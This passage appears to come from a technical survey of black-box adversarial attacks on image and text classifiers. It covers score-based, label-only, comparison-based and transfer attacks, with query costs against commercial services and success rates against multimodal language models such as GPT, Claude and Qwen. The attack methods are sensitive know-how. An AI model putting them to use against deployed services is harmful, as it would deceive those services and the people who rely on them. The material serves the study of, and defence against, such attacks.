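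On 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and a budget of 0.05, Square Attack fooled InceptionV3 every time, with a median of 2,859 queries and a mean of 4,584. The NES experiment used the same network, budget and choice of targets, so the results are comparable, and Square Attack's median was about a quarter of that for NES. Untargeted attacks on the same network needed a median of only 24 queries, so targeting a label chosen in advance took more than a hundred times as many.

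Square Attack does less well when the limit applies to total distance. With a limit of 5 and at most 60,000 queries, it failed on 33.5% of targeted attempts, compared with 25.5% for SimBA.

The size of the changes also matters in practice. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES on a network that accepts pixel values of any precision, and their probes changed a typical value by about 0.001. An ordinary image file stores values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, and would round most of these changes away. An attacker who has to upload ordinary files therefore needs larger changes. Square Attack's changes of 0.1 are large enough to survive this rounding, and they are also more likely to show up in scores that the service has rounded.

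Doing without the gradient can even be an advantage, because some networks have gradients that mislead an attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a classifier for handwritten digits whose designers had trained it to resist attacks. At a total distance of 2.5, a standard white-box attack that followed the gradient from 100 different starting points left it 36% accurate. One run of Square Attack, limited to 10,000 queries per image, brought that down to 2.4%. (An attacker who holds the parameters can of course run Square Attack as well.)

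### Evolutionary search

GenAttack keeps several candidate images and breeds new ones from the best. Alzantot and colleagues start with six copies of the original image, each with different random noise inside the budget, and rate each copy by its fitness:

log F_t − log(sum of the scores of all other classes).

The search keeps the fittest image unchanged. To fill each of the other five places, it draws two parents at random, favoring fitter images, and builds a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other. It then adds noise to some of the child's values, clips the result to the budget and rates the new generation. A larger population would need fewer generations but more queries for each. In tests on 20 images, a population of six was a good compromise.

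With a perturbation budget of 0.05, GenAttack reached the target class for all 100 ImageNet images, using a median of 11,081 queries. Alzantot and colleagues conclude that it needs 25% fewer queries than NES, for which they list a median of 14,737. But Ilyas and colleagues published a median of 11,550 for NES on their own 1,000 images, which reduces the difference to 4%. On samples of this size, the two methods are about equally good.

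### What an attacker knows about images in advance

All of these searches treat the model as unknown, but an attacker knows a lot about photographs and the networks that classify them. Much of the progress since ZOO has come from using that knowledge.

Smooth changes, which shift neighbouring pixels together, affect a classifier more reliably than scattered ones. On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that moving a randomly chosen pixel value up or down lowered the correct class's score in 73% of cases, while adding or subtracting a randomly chosen smooth wave across the whole image lowered it in 98%. When SimBA used the lowest-frequency eighth of these waves first, and added higher frequencies only when those ran out, the median for targeted attacks fell from 7,038 queries to 4,854. But this version failed on about 2.5% of the images even after 60,000 queries, whereas the pixel version had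 no failures. The waves did not help on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

Another way to keep changes smooth is to search on a coarse grid and enlarge the result to the size of the image. ZOO began with a grid of 32 by 32, which reduces 268,203 values to 3,072. Chen and colleagues found no successful change for the bagel on that grid, so they moved to finer grids as the search went on. The attack failed without this gradual refinement. They also concentrated on the regions that had changed most, which shortened the search by about 2,200 rounds. In GenAttack, Alzantot and colleagues used a grid of 96 by 96 and reduced the random noise whenever the search got stuck. Without these two measures, the attack needed a median of 97,493 queries, nearly nine times as many as with them.

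Square Attack relies on knowing that the network's first layer consists of filters that each process a small patch of the image, for example 3 by 3 pixels. A change affects a filter most when it covers the whole patch. If the attacker may alter 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and 36 scattered pixels usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square contains the most complete patches for a given number of pixels. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels independently took 401 queries on average, and changing squares of uniform colour took 73. Some networks react so strongly to the stripes the attack starts with that no search is necessary. On VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1.

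Attackers can also reuse what they have already measured. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES-style estimates are in a certain sense the best possible for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Prior knowledge could therefore save many queries where better statistics alone would not. Their method keeps a running estimate of the gradient from step to step, holds it uniform across neighbouring pixels and corrects it with each new measurement. They reported that it took two to four times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks and failed two to five times less often.

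The gain does not appear in every setting. In the targeted comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the same method needed a median of 18,053 queries and failed on 7.5% of the images. Plain NES had needed fewer queries and failed less often in its original experiment, though with a limit of one million queries instead of 100,000.

### What the attacks cost

The table applies Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries to the median successful targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier. Clarifai's model had only two classes, so its price is only a reference point, and nobody paid it for these attacks. The limit of 0.05 applies to each pixel value.

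| Attack | Limit on the change | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, as run by Alzantot and colleagues | about 0.05 | 18% | 2,611,456 | $6,267 |
| NES, top class and its score only | 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| NES, all scores | 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| GenAttack | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | $27 |
| SimBA, single pixel values | total distance | 100% | 7,038 | $17 |
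| SimBA, slow waves | total distance | about 97.5% | 4,854 | $12 |
| Square Attack | 0.05 | 100% | 2,859 | $7 |

Measuring one gradient one pixel value at a time would cost $1,287, enough to pay for about 46 complete NES attacks or nearly 190 Square Attacks. Clarifai's 2,500 free queries would cover most of a typical Square Attack. Google charged less. In 2019, Guo and colleagues put its price at $1.50 per 1,000 queries, or $7.50 for the 5,000 queries they allowed per image.

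These medians exclude failed searches, which can cost more than the successful ones. A search that runs to the limit of one million queries costs $2,400. With all scores available, NES failed on 0.8% of the images, which adds about $19 to the average cost per image. With only the top class and its score, it failed on 6.4%, which adds about $154, more than the $119 for a typical success. An attacker who can choose the image can avoid most of this expense by giving up early and trying another image.

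## How does an attacker search when the service returns only a label or text?

Suppose the service labels the photograph of skiers "skiing" and returns nothing else. The attacker can try thousands of small changes to the picture and still get "skiing", even when a change brings the picture closer to "dog". A small change affects the label only near the boundary between two labels, so the attacker has to search there.

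As in the search with partial scores, the attacker works in reverse, starting with a photograph of a dog and making it look more and more like the skiers for as long as the service keeps returning "dog". Lowd and Meek's spammer did much the same with an email, but an email has only a short list of differences to remove, while an image has hundreds of thousands. Simply blending the two photographs usually changes the label while the dog is still plainly visible, so the attacker has to find a better way to change the image.

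### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, took a random one. Their Boundary Attack needs a single image that already has the wanted label. For a targeted attack, any picture that the model puts in the target class will do. For an untargeted attack, an image of pure noise is enough if the model labels it differently from the original. Call the distance between the current image and the original D. Each round has three steps:

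1. Draw random noise for every pixel value and scale it to a small fraction of D.
2. Move sideways: add the noise, then adjust the result so that its distance from the original is still D. Query it, and start again if it has lost the wanted label.
3. Move inward: shift the image straight towards the original by another small fraction of D. Query it, and keep it if the label holds.

The sideways move doesn't shorten the distance by itself, but it takes the image along the boundary to places where there is room to move inward. If each inward move covers 1% of the remaining distance, 69 successful ones halve it.

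The attack adjusts the lengths of its sideways and inward moves as it goes. If the boundary is almost flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should keep the label. A much lower share means the boundary bends over that length, so the attack shortens the move. If the share is close to half or higher, the attack lengthens the move. It also adjusts the inward move based on its success rate, and stops when there is no room left to move inward.

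The walk ends about as close to the original image as gradient-based attacks do. Brendel and colleagues measured the mean squared change per pixel value and took the median over 250 ImageNet images. The table gives the square root of their figures for untargeted attacks, in ten-thousandths of the range from black to white. DeepFool is a white-box attack that repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps to the nearest boundary.

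| Attack | Uses the gradient | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | yes | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | yes | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| DeepFool | yes | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Boundary Attack | no | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

In targeted attacks on VGG-19, the typical change to an image was 0.0031 for the Boundary Attack and 0.0024 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both are smaller than the rounding step of an ordinary image file, 0.0039, so an attacker who uploads such files could not use most of this precision.

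The Boundary Attack's precision is also expensive. On ResNet-50, it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, which would cost $2,880 at Clarifai's 2018 price. DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. But most of the Boundary Attack's queries make improvements too small to see. In one targeted run, Brendel and colleagues turned a photograph of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat that the model still labelled a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, or $24, no trace of the dog was visible.

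Defences that work only by spoiling the gradient also do not stop a search that relies on labels alone. On networks protected by defensive distillation, the single gradient step failed altogether. The Boundary Attack still succeeded, though its typical change to the image was larger than on the unprotected network, by 8% for handwritten digits and 52% for CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The test on Clarifai

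Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that recognises over 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photographs to a square, reduced them to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that the service identified the brand or person correctly. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top-ranked name.

The attack found altered images that fooled each model, and most were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. But the models were harder to fool than VGG-19. For most pictures, the typical change per pixel value was between 0.03 and 0.1, roughly 60 to 190 times the figure for VGG-19, and some of the altered images were slightly noisy. For a few pictures, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the change was as small as on the research networks.

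The attacks were untargeted, and a reply of "none" counted as a success. Brendel and colleagues chose the pictures themselves, showed five for each model, and reported neither a success rate nor the number of queries. The test therefore shows that label-only search can work on a commercial service, but not how often it works or whether an attacker could have made the service name a particular celebrity.

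### Binary search and yes-or-no measurements

The Boundary Attack wastes information by discarding every move that loses the label the attacker wants, since a failed move also shows which side of the boundary a point is on. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failed and successful moves to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

The three-pixel classifier from earlier labels an image as cat when 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.3 is above zero. An attacker who sees only labels wants it to label the cat image (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) as dog, and starts from a real dog image, (0.3, 0.7, 1.0).

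The attacker first queries the point halfway between the two images. The service labels it dog, so the boundary lies in the half nearer the cat image. The point a quarter of the way from the cat image is still labeled cat, so the boundary lies between a quarter and a half of the way along. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of the line. The crossing point is 40% of the way along, at (0.42, 0.64, 0.64). Its distance from the cat image is 0.256, nearly five times the shortest successful change of 0.055.

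From the crossing point, the attacker takes tiny steps in six random directions and queries each result. Steps along (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) return "cat". Steps along (0, 0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, −0.6) return "dog". Adding up the dog directions and subtracting the cat directions gives (−2.8, 1.2, 0.4), which is about 19 degrees from the ideal direction, (−3, 2, −0.5).

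The attacker now moves 0.256 along the estimated direction, checks that the new image is still a dog and runs another binary search between it and the cat image. The new crossing point is 0.081 from the cat image, whereas the dog image that the attacker started from was 0.640 away. The attacker has cut the distance by 87% in 27 queries without seeing any scores.

HopSkipJump repeats these steps, with 100 random directions in the first round and more in later ones. If a move along the estimated direction loses the label, the attack halves the move until the label holds. For B directions u, the estimate is

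(1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b,

where φ_b is +1 if the step along u_b keeps the wanted label and −1 if it does not, and φ̄ is the average of these answers. Subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy when the starting point is slightly off the boundary and one answer is more common than the other.

In a real image, a binary search of ten queries does not locate the boundary precisely enough. A random step of length δ moves the image only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary, where d is the number of pixel values. If the search stops farther from the boundary than that, nearly all the steps give the same label. HopSkipJump's standard settings therefore use 26 queries per binary search for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

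### How much a yes-or-no answer is worth

Once the image is on the boundary, the attacker loses surprisingly little by seeing only labels. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate how good an estimate is when the attacker learns only the sign of the slope along each of q directions. The average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

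(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d,

compared with q/d for exact slopes. With 100 directions and a 224 by 224 image, the cosine is about 0.021 for signs and 0.026 for exact slopes. The extra cost of label-only search must come mainly from elsewhere. The attacker has to start from a different photograph, far from the original, and return to the boundary after every move.

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images and the same starting photographs for both. In targeted attacks, the median distance from the original image was 38.8 for HopSkipJump and 82.9 for the Boundary Attack after 5,000 queries, and 11.0 and 40.9 after 20,000. A distance of 11 means a typical change of 0.028 per pixel value. Chen and colleagues judge that targeted images closely resemble the original after 10,000 to 20,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reaches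 a distance of 0.96. In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump reached 0.84 after 20,000 queries.

HopSkipJump can also minimise the largest change to any pixel value. After 20,000 queries, the median for targeted attacks was 0.091, nearly twice the limit of 0.05 that most of the score-based attacks kept to. Square Attack met that limit after a median of 2,859 queries, though on a different network. Hiding the scores therefore seems to multiply the queries needed for a targeted attack by at least seven. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 20,000 queries cost $48. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so 20,000 would have taken about 11 minutes.

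Rounding is an even bigger obstacle here than for NES. When the current image is at a distance of 10 from the original, HopSkipJump's test steps change a typical pixel value by less than a millionth. An attacker who uploads ordinary image files has to take much larger steps, and the boundary may not be nearly flat over that distance.

### Rebuilding a score from noise

Ilyas and colleagues took another route in the 2018 study that introduced the NES attack. NES needs a score, so they constructed one from labels. They add random noise to the image many times, query every noisy copy and record how often the copies get the target label. An image well inside the "dog" region keeps its label under almost any noise, while an image near the edge loses it in a good share of the copies. This share rises and falls roughly as the hidden score does:

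S(x) = (1/m) · Σ R(x + μnᵢ).

Here m is the number of noisy copies, nᵢ is a random noise pattern and μ is its strength. If the service returns one label, R can be 1 when that label is the target and 0 otherwise. If the service returns a ranked list, as Google Photos did, R increases as the target moves up the list. The rest of the search is the same as for partial scores.

The method reached the target class for 90 of 100 ImageNet images within the budget of 0.05, but the median attack took 2.7 million queries. When the service also returned the score of its top label, the median was 49,624, about 54 times lower. Nearly all of this difference arises because the label-only attack is set to query 50 noisy copies of each image. NES uses 50 images to estimate a gradient, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. The median label-only attack would cost $6,480 at Clarifai's price and take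 25 hours at Google's rate limit.

Even 50 copies give a crude score. When the true share is one half, the measured share is typically off by about 7 percentage points, which can easily hide the small differences NES needs to measure. HopSkipJump uses the same answers more efficiently because each one tests a new direction. On a flat boundary, 2,500 yes-or-no answers along 2,500 directions give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.08. With the same number of answers, NES tests only 25 directions, and its cosine would be about 0.01 even if the rebuilt score were exact.

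### Choosing a direction instead of a point

Much of the later work instead treats the problem as a search for the direction from the original image in which the wanted label is nearest. For a direction θ, let f(θ) be the distance to the first point that has this label. Measuring f(θ) takes a whole binary search, but comparing two directions takes only one query. The attacker moves the current distance from the original image in a slightly different direction and checks the label. If it is the wanted one, the distance in the new direction is no greater than the current distance.

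Xu and colleagues' method, ARS-OPT, adds momentum. It combines the current direction with the trend of earlier steps and estimates the gradient of f at a point slightly ahead. They prove that an idealised version converges faster than Sign-OPT, an earlier attack of this kind. However, the proof assumes that f is smooth and convex, which a neural network does not guarantee, so their experiments are better evidence. The table gives the mean distance from the original in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, after 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

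| Attack | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Inception-v4, 20,000 | Swin Transformer, 10,000 | Swin Transformer, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 33.0 | 19.5 | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 27.5 | 16.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 24.0 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT on a coarse grid | 15.4 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

The coarse grid has 56 by 56 points and keeps the changes smooth. The grid helped more than momentum on Inception-v4, while momentum helped more on the Swin Transformer. With both, the attack got closer to the original in 10,000 queries than HopSkipJump did in 20,000.

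A faster search helps only once the attacker has a direction that leads to the target label. Such a direction is especially hard to find for attacks that, like Square Attack, shift every pixel value up or down by the same amount. The attacker can derive a pattern of shifts from a photograph of the target class by recording only whether each value is higher or lower than in the original image, but this discards most of the information in the photograph. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *GuidedRay* that on an ImageNet classifier only 10% of these patterns led to the target class at any strength, compared with 0.5% of patterns derived from photographs of other classes.

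GuidedRay therefore tries many patterns, testing each with a single query. To make a pattern, it rotates, crops or recolours a photograph of the target class, or adds noise to it, and derives the pattern from the result. Once a pattern works, the attack flips blocks of it between up and down and keeps the flips that let it succeed with a smaller shift.

With one photograph of the target class, GuidedRay succeeded on 40% of 1,000 ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, compared with 36% for HopSkipJump. With 30 photographs it succeeded on 77%, and collecting more photographs is much easier than getting round a query limit. But this test allowed perturbations of up to 0.2, four times the usual limit, and changes of that size can be plainly visible. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, the attack succeeded on 81% of images. Against two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples,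 it succeeded on 5.7%, and none of the other attacks exceeded 1.3%. Making a model more robust may protect it better than returning only a label.

### Asking a model to compare two images

Many services now run on language models that accept images and reply in text. An attacker can ask such a model how sure it is of what a picture shows, but Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, found that the answer is a poor substitute for a confidence score. They altered a picture of a dog step by step and asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model with public parameters, to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that the picture contained a dog. Almost all its ratings were 0, 5 or 95. A search cannot use such ratings, because a small improvement leaves them unchanged.

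Comparisons worked better. Zhang and colleagues showed the model two versions of the picture, asked which was less likely to contain a dog, and checked the answers against Qwen's internal scores. The model wrongly chose the new version only when the two versions were nearly equal. More often it missed a real improvement, which slows the search but does not move it in the wrong direction.

The attack is Square Attack with a different test for keeping a change. It changes a random square of the current image, asks the model to compare the two versions, and keeps the change if the model picks the new one. The attacker doesn't need to start from an image of the target class, because the comparisons guide the search even far from the decision boundary.

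Zhang and colleagues tested this on 57 ImageNet photographs that all the models had recognised correctly, with 1,000 queries per image and a budget of 32/255, or about 0.125. An untargeted attack succeeded if the model then answered that the picture did not contain the object. For some models, they also ran the search with log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each word of its answer.

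| Model | Success with comparisons | Success with log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | not available |
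| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | not available |

Withholding log-probabilities gave most of these models only partial protection. It did not protect the larger Llama model, where attacks using comparisons did better than attacks using log-probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they are better at comparing images. The Qwen models fit that pattern, and the smallest always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the two. The evidence from the other families is weaker. The two Llama results differ by a single photograph, and Claude Haiku 3.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, was the easiest to fool. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

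Targeted attacks were harder. Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether the picture contained the target object but not the original one, and counted a yes as success. This test is easier than getting the model to name the target object unprompted, yet comparisons alone never produced a targeted success on the Qwen and Llama models. The largest gain was on GPT-5 mini, where the success rate rose from 70.1% to 79.0%. Since the models had recognised all the original photographs, the 70.1% presumably comes from images the researchers had already prepared on other models, with the comparisons adding about nine points.

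The budget was also large. In one logged run on a picture of a fish, the model's stated reason for its choices was that coloured shapes were covering the fish. A person would probably have noticed the shapes too. Part of the measured success may therefore come from hiding the object rather than from a subtle change that only a machine would misread.

### Replacing words

Attacking a text classifier requires a different kind of search because words can't be adjusted slightly, as pixel brightness can. The attacker can only replace, delete or misspell them. Instead of using a perturbation budget, researchers measure the share of words changed and how similar the original and altered texts are in meaning.

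A typical attack on a text classifier first removes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label drops, to find the words that matter most. It then tries replacements for those words and keeps the ones that lower the confidence further, until the label changes. This is a score-based search much like SimBA, except that it changes words instead of pixels.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to propose replacement words. The model starts from BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, and reinforcement learning rewards it for every drop in the target model's confidence. During the attack, it suggests up to 40 replacements for each of the three most important words.

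The attack was tested on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, replacing the full stop at the end of a sentence with the letter "g" changed the answer from "follows", with 92% confidence, to "neither", with 58%. Across three test sets, the attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%. It used 13 to 16 queries on average and changed 3% to 5% of the words.

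These query counts exclude training, during which the attacker also queries the target model. An attacker facing a commercial service would have to pay for those queries or train on a substitute. Training improves the attack only slightly. When BERT proposed the words without this training, the same search reduced the target's accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7% and needed 14 to 32 queries. All the attacks were untargeted, so either of the two wrong answers counted as success, and some replacements may have changed the relation between the sentences so that the new answer was correct.

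Chen and colleagues list four attacks that use only the label. These reduced accuracy to between 1.3% and 2.9%, about as low as RL-ATTACK did, but changed 11% to 20% of the words. All four are listed with exactly 1,000 queries, which looks more like a limit than a measured average. As with images, hiding confidence scores seems to make the search longer and the changes larger, but it does not prevent the attack.

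## Can an attacker prepare the attack on a different model?

In all the searches described so far, the attacker learns about the target model by querying it, often thousands of times for a single image. An attacker can instead obtain another model that does the same job, compute exact gradients on it, and send the target only the finished image. The second model is called a surrogate, and the method is called a transfer attack. It needs no search queries, so query prices and rate limits hardly matter, but it works only if both models share the weakness the image exploits.

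The three-pixel classifier shows that an attack can transfer even when the surrogate only roughly resembles the target. The target has the weights 3, −2 and 0.5, which the attacker does not know. Suppose the attacker trains another cat-and-dog classifier and gets the weights 2, −1 and −0.4. Based on these weights, the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the other two. Raising the third pixel increases the target's g, but a shift of 0.05 per pixel still brings g down from 0.2 to −0.025 overall, and the label becomes dog. If the surrogate had also had the wrong sign for the second pixel, the attack would have failed.

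### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

An attacker without labelled training data can have the target model supply the labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with classifiers of handwritten digits, using nothing but the top label. Querying random noise got them nowhere, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. So they began with 100 or 150 real digits and enlarged the set in rounds:

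1. Query the target with every new image in the set and record the label.
2. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
3. For images x in the set, add a new image, x + λ · sign(∇F(x)), where F is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave to x, and λ is 0.1.

The third step moves each image in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. The target's labels for the moved images should help locate its boundaries better than labels for randomly chosen points.

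Adding a new image for every existing one doubles the set each round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues reduced the number of queries by extending only a fixed number of images per round after the first few. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also found it useful to switch between adding and subtracting the step every few rounds, because the images otherwise drift out of the valid range of pixel values. In one test, this switching raised the surrogate's agreement with the target from 78% to 89%.

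Papernot and colleagues attacked three commercial services that trained a classifier on a customer's data and then hosted it. They made the final images by taking one gradient step on the surrogate with a perturbation budget of 0.3. That is six times the usual budget for photographs, though people can still read the digits. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of 10,000 altered digits. With surrogates trained on only 800 queries, the rates were 96.19% for Amazon's classifier and 88.94% for Google's. The classifiers also misread 5% to 8% of unaltered digits. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 800 queries would cost $1.92, and the attacker pays only once because the same surrogate works for every image.

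These attacks were untargeted, and the results suggest that targeted ones would have worked poorly. As the allowed perturbation grew, MetaMind's classifier labeled most of the altered digits 4 or 8, so few of them would have helped an attacker who needed a 7.

In all three tests, Papernot and colleagues also supplied the training data by uploading the MNIST training digits to the service, which hid only the model it built from them. They did not train the surrogates on those digits, but most of their starting images also came from MNIST. As a check, they started instead from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, and MetaMind's classifier still mislabelled 78.72% of the resulting attack images. This makes the attack more credible against a digit classifier that someone else trained, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would work against a company that trains on data nobody else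 has, for a task whose typical inputs an outsider cannot draw.

The two surrogates for MetaMind were less accurate than the target, scoring 81% and 67% on ordinary digits against its roughly 95%. On a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained themselves, the least accurate of three surrogates produced images that transferred at least as well as those from the other two. A surrogate only needs decision boundaries in roughly the right places, which is much easier to achieve than recovering the target's parameters.

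A surrogate can be more useful to the attacker than the target's own gradient. Defensive distillation flattens the gradient around the training images, so a gradient step computed on a distilled network mostly fails, but the same step computed on an ordinary surrogate regularly fooled the distilled network. Training the target on adversarial examples was a more effective defense. When those examples had changes of up to 0.3, only 1.3% of transferred images with the same limit fooled the target.

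### Public networks as surrogates

For photographs, an attacker can often download a surrogate instead of training one. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used five public ImageNet networks: three versions of ResNet (50, 101 and 152 layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, gave each a target label far from the true one, and prepared altered images on one network to test on the others.

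Untargeted attacks mostly transferred. The other networks gave the correct label for between 5% and 39% of the images, depending on the pair. With random noise of about the same strength, they labeled 67% to 86% correctly. But the changes had to be fairly large, about 0.09 per pixel value on average. When Liu and colleagues kept the changes to about 0.005, the images still fooled the network they were made on, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of them correctly.

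Every image altered to receive a particular label received it from the network used to make the image, but at most 4% received it from any other network. Making the changes larger did not help.

Liu and colleagues then prepared each image on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. They looked for the image x that minimises

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x) ),

where Jᵢ(x) is the probability that network i gives to the target label and each weight αᵢ is a quarter. An image that exploits a quirk of one network can raise the sum to 0.25 at most. To go higher, it has to work on several networks, and a change that works on several is more likely to work on one more.

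| Network attacked | Best single surrogate | Other four networks together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The images made on four networks had larger changes, about 0.12 instead of 0.09. That does not explain the gain, because images made on a single surrogate with the same larger changes still transferred their target label at most 5% of the time. Similarity between the networks probably explains some of it. Whenever the attacked network was a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were ResNets too. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relative among their surrogates, so their results are the better guide to a secret model of unknown design. In untargeted attacks, the fifth network labeled at most 6% of the ensemble's images correctly, even with smaller changes than before.

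Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, whose model and training data they knew nothing about. Clarifai returned labels close to the target for 2% of 100 targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, and for 18% of 100 made on four networks. For an altered image of a rosehip with the target "stupa" (a Buddhist shrine), it returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so Liu and colleagues judged by eye which were close, a looser test than an exact match. Each image took only one query. At the 18% rate, an attacker who can choose among photographs would need to try five or six on average to get one success, whereas score-based searches need thousands of queries for one image.

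### What the models have in common

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offers one explanation for why an image made to fool one network can also fool another. Models trained for the same task on similar data learn similar weights. An adversarial change follows those weights, so a change made for one model also works on the others.

Papernot and colleagues found some support for this on images of digits. They compared the signs of the gradient on each surrogate and on its target, pixel by pixel, over 10,000 images. A statistical test showed that the signs were not independent, with scores between about 61,000 and 89,000, compared with 596 for two random patterns. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and it grew as the surrogate was trained. The two models seem to rely on the same features. However, the test score is a poor measure of how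 well an attack will transfer, because the attack images from the surrogate with the lowest score transferred best.

On ImageNet the shared-weights explanation looks weaker. Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine between the gradients of each pair of networks was between 0.01 and 0.04, which they describe as almost orthogonal. Even the three ResNets had little in common by this measure.

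But a cosine of 0.02 is well above chance, since two random directions in a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, typically have a cosine of about 0.003. On a linear classifier, a change in a direction with a cosine of 0.02 has to be 50 times as long as the shortest one that works. The best white-box attack on ResNet-50 in the earlier comparison with the Boundary Attack needed a typical change of about 0.0003 per pixel value, and 50 times that is roughly 0.014. Liu and colleagues allowed 0.09, which is well above this estimate, and their small changes of 0.005 are below it. The estimate is crude because real boundaries curve, but it fits both results. Untargeted attacks may transfer simply because the shortest successful change is so small that an attacker can aim badly and still succeed.

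Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the shape of the boundaries. They drew a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other, and recorded how each of five networks labelled the points on it. The region where the label was correct had much the same outline for all five, so a change that moved the image out of this region on one network tended to do so on the others. Farther out, the networks gave different labels, and this was true even among the ResNets.

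This explains why untargeted attacks transfer better than targeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct label's region, and the boundary of that region is similar across networks. A targeted attack has to move the image into the chosen label's region, which lies in different places in different networks. Two networks fooled by the same image still give the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, which is more often than expected by chance with 999 wrong labels available. Part of that overlap comes from a few catch-all labels, such as "jigsaw puzzle", which the networks gave to between 7% and 15% of the altered images.

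The plane also contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels, depending on the network, so most labels could not be reached within it. A single gradient step moves along only one line in such a plane, and it reached the target label about 1% of the time, even on the network that supplied the gradient. The targeted attacks that worked took 100 steps and corrected their direction after each one.

Liu and colleagues drew a second plane, through a targeted image made on every network except ResNet-101. The target label's regions on the four surrogates lined up closely. ResNet-101's region for that label was much smaller but had nearly the same centre. This suggests that a targeted image transfers best when it lies deep inside the surrogates' shared region, because an image near the edge would fall outside ResNet-101's smaller one. However, both planes come from a single photograph.

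### Closed models that describe images

A multimodal model such as GPT-5.4 takes pictures and text and answers in text, so an attacker has no list of labels to aim at. Most of these models start with an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, which a language model then takes as input. Many models with published designs use an encoder that anyone can download, often a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Companies with closed models do not say which encoder they use, so attackers use the public ones as surrogates and hope that the features are similar enough for the attack to carry over.

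To make a model describe a photograph of skiers as a dog, the attacker picks a photograph of a dog, t, and alters the skiers until the encoder's features for the two pictures match. The quantity to minimise is

1 − cos( z(x′), z(t) ),

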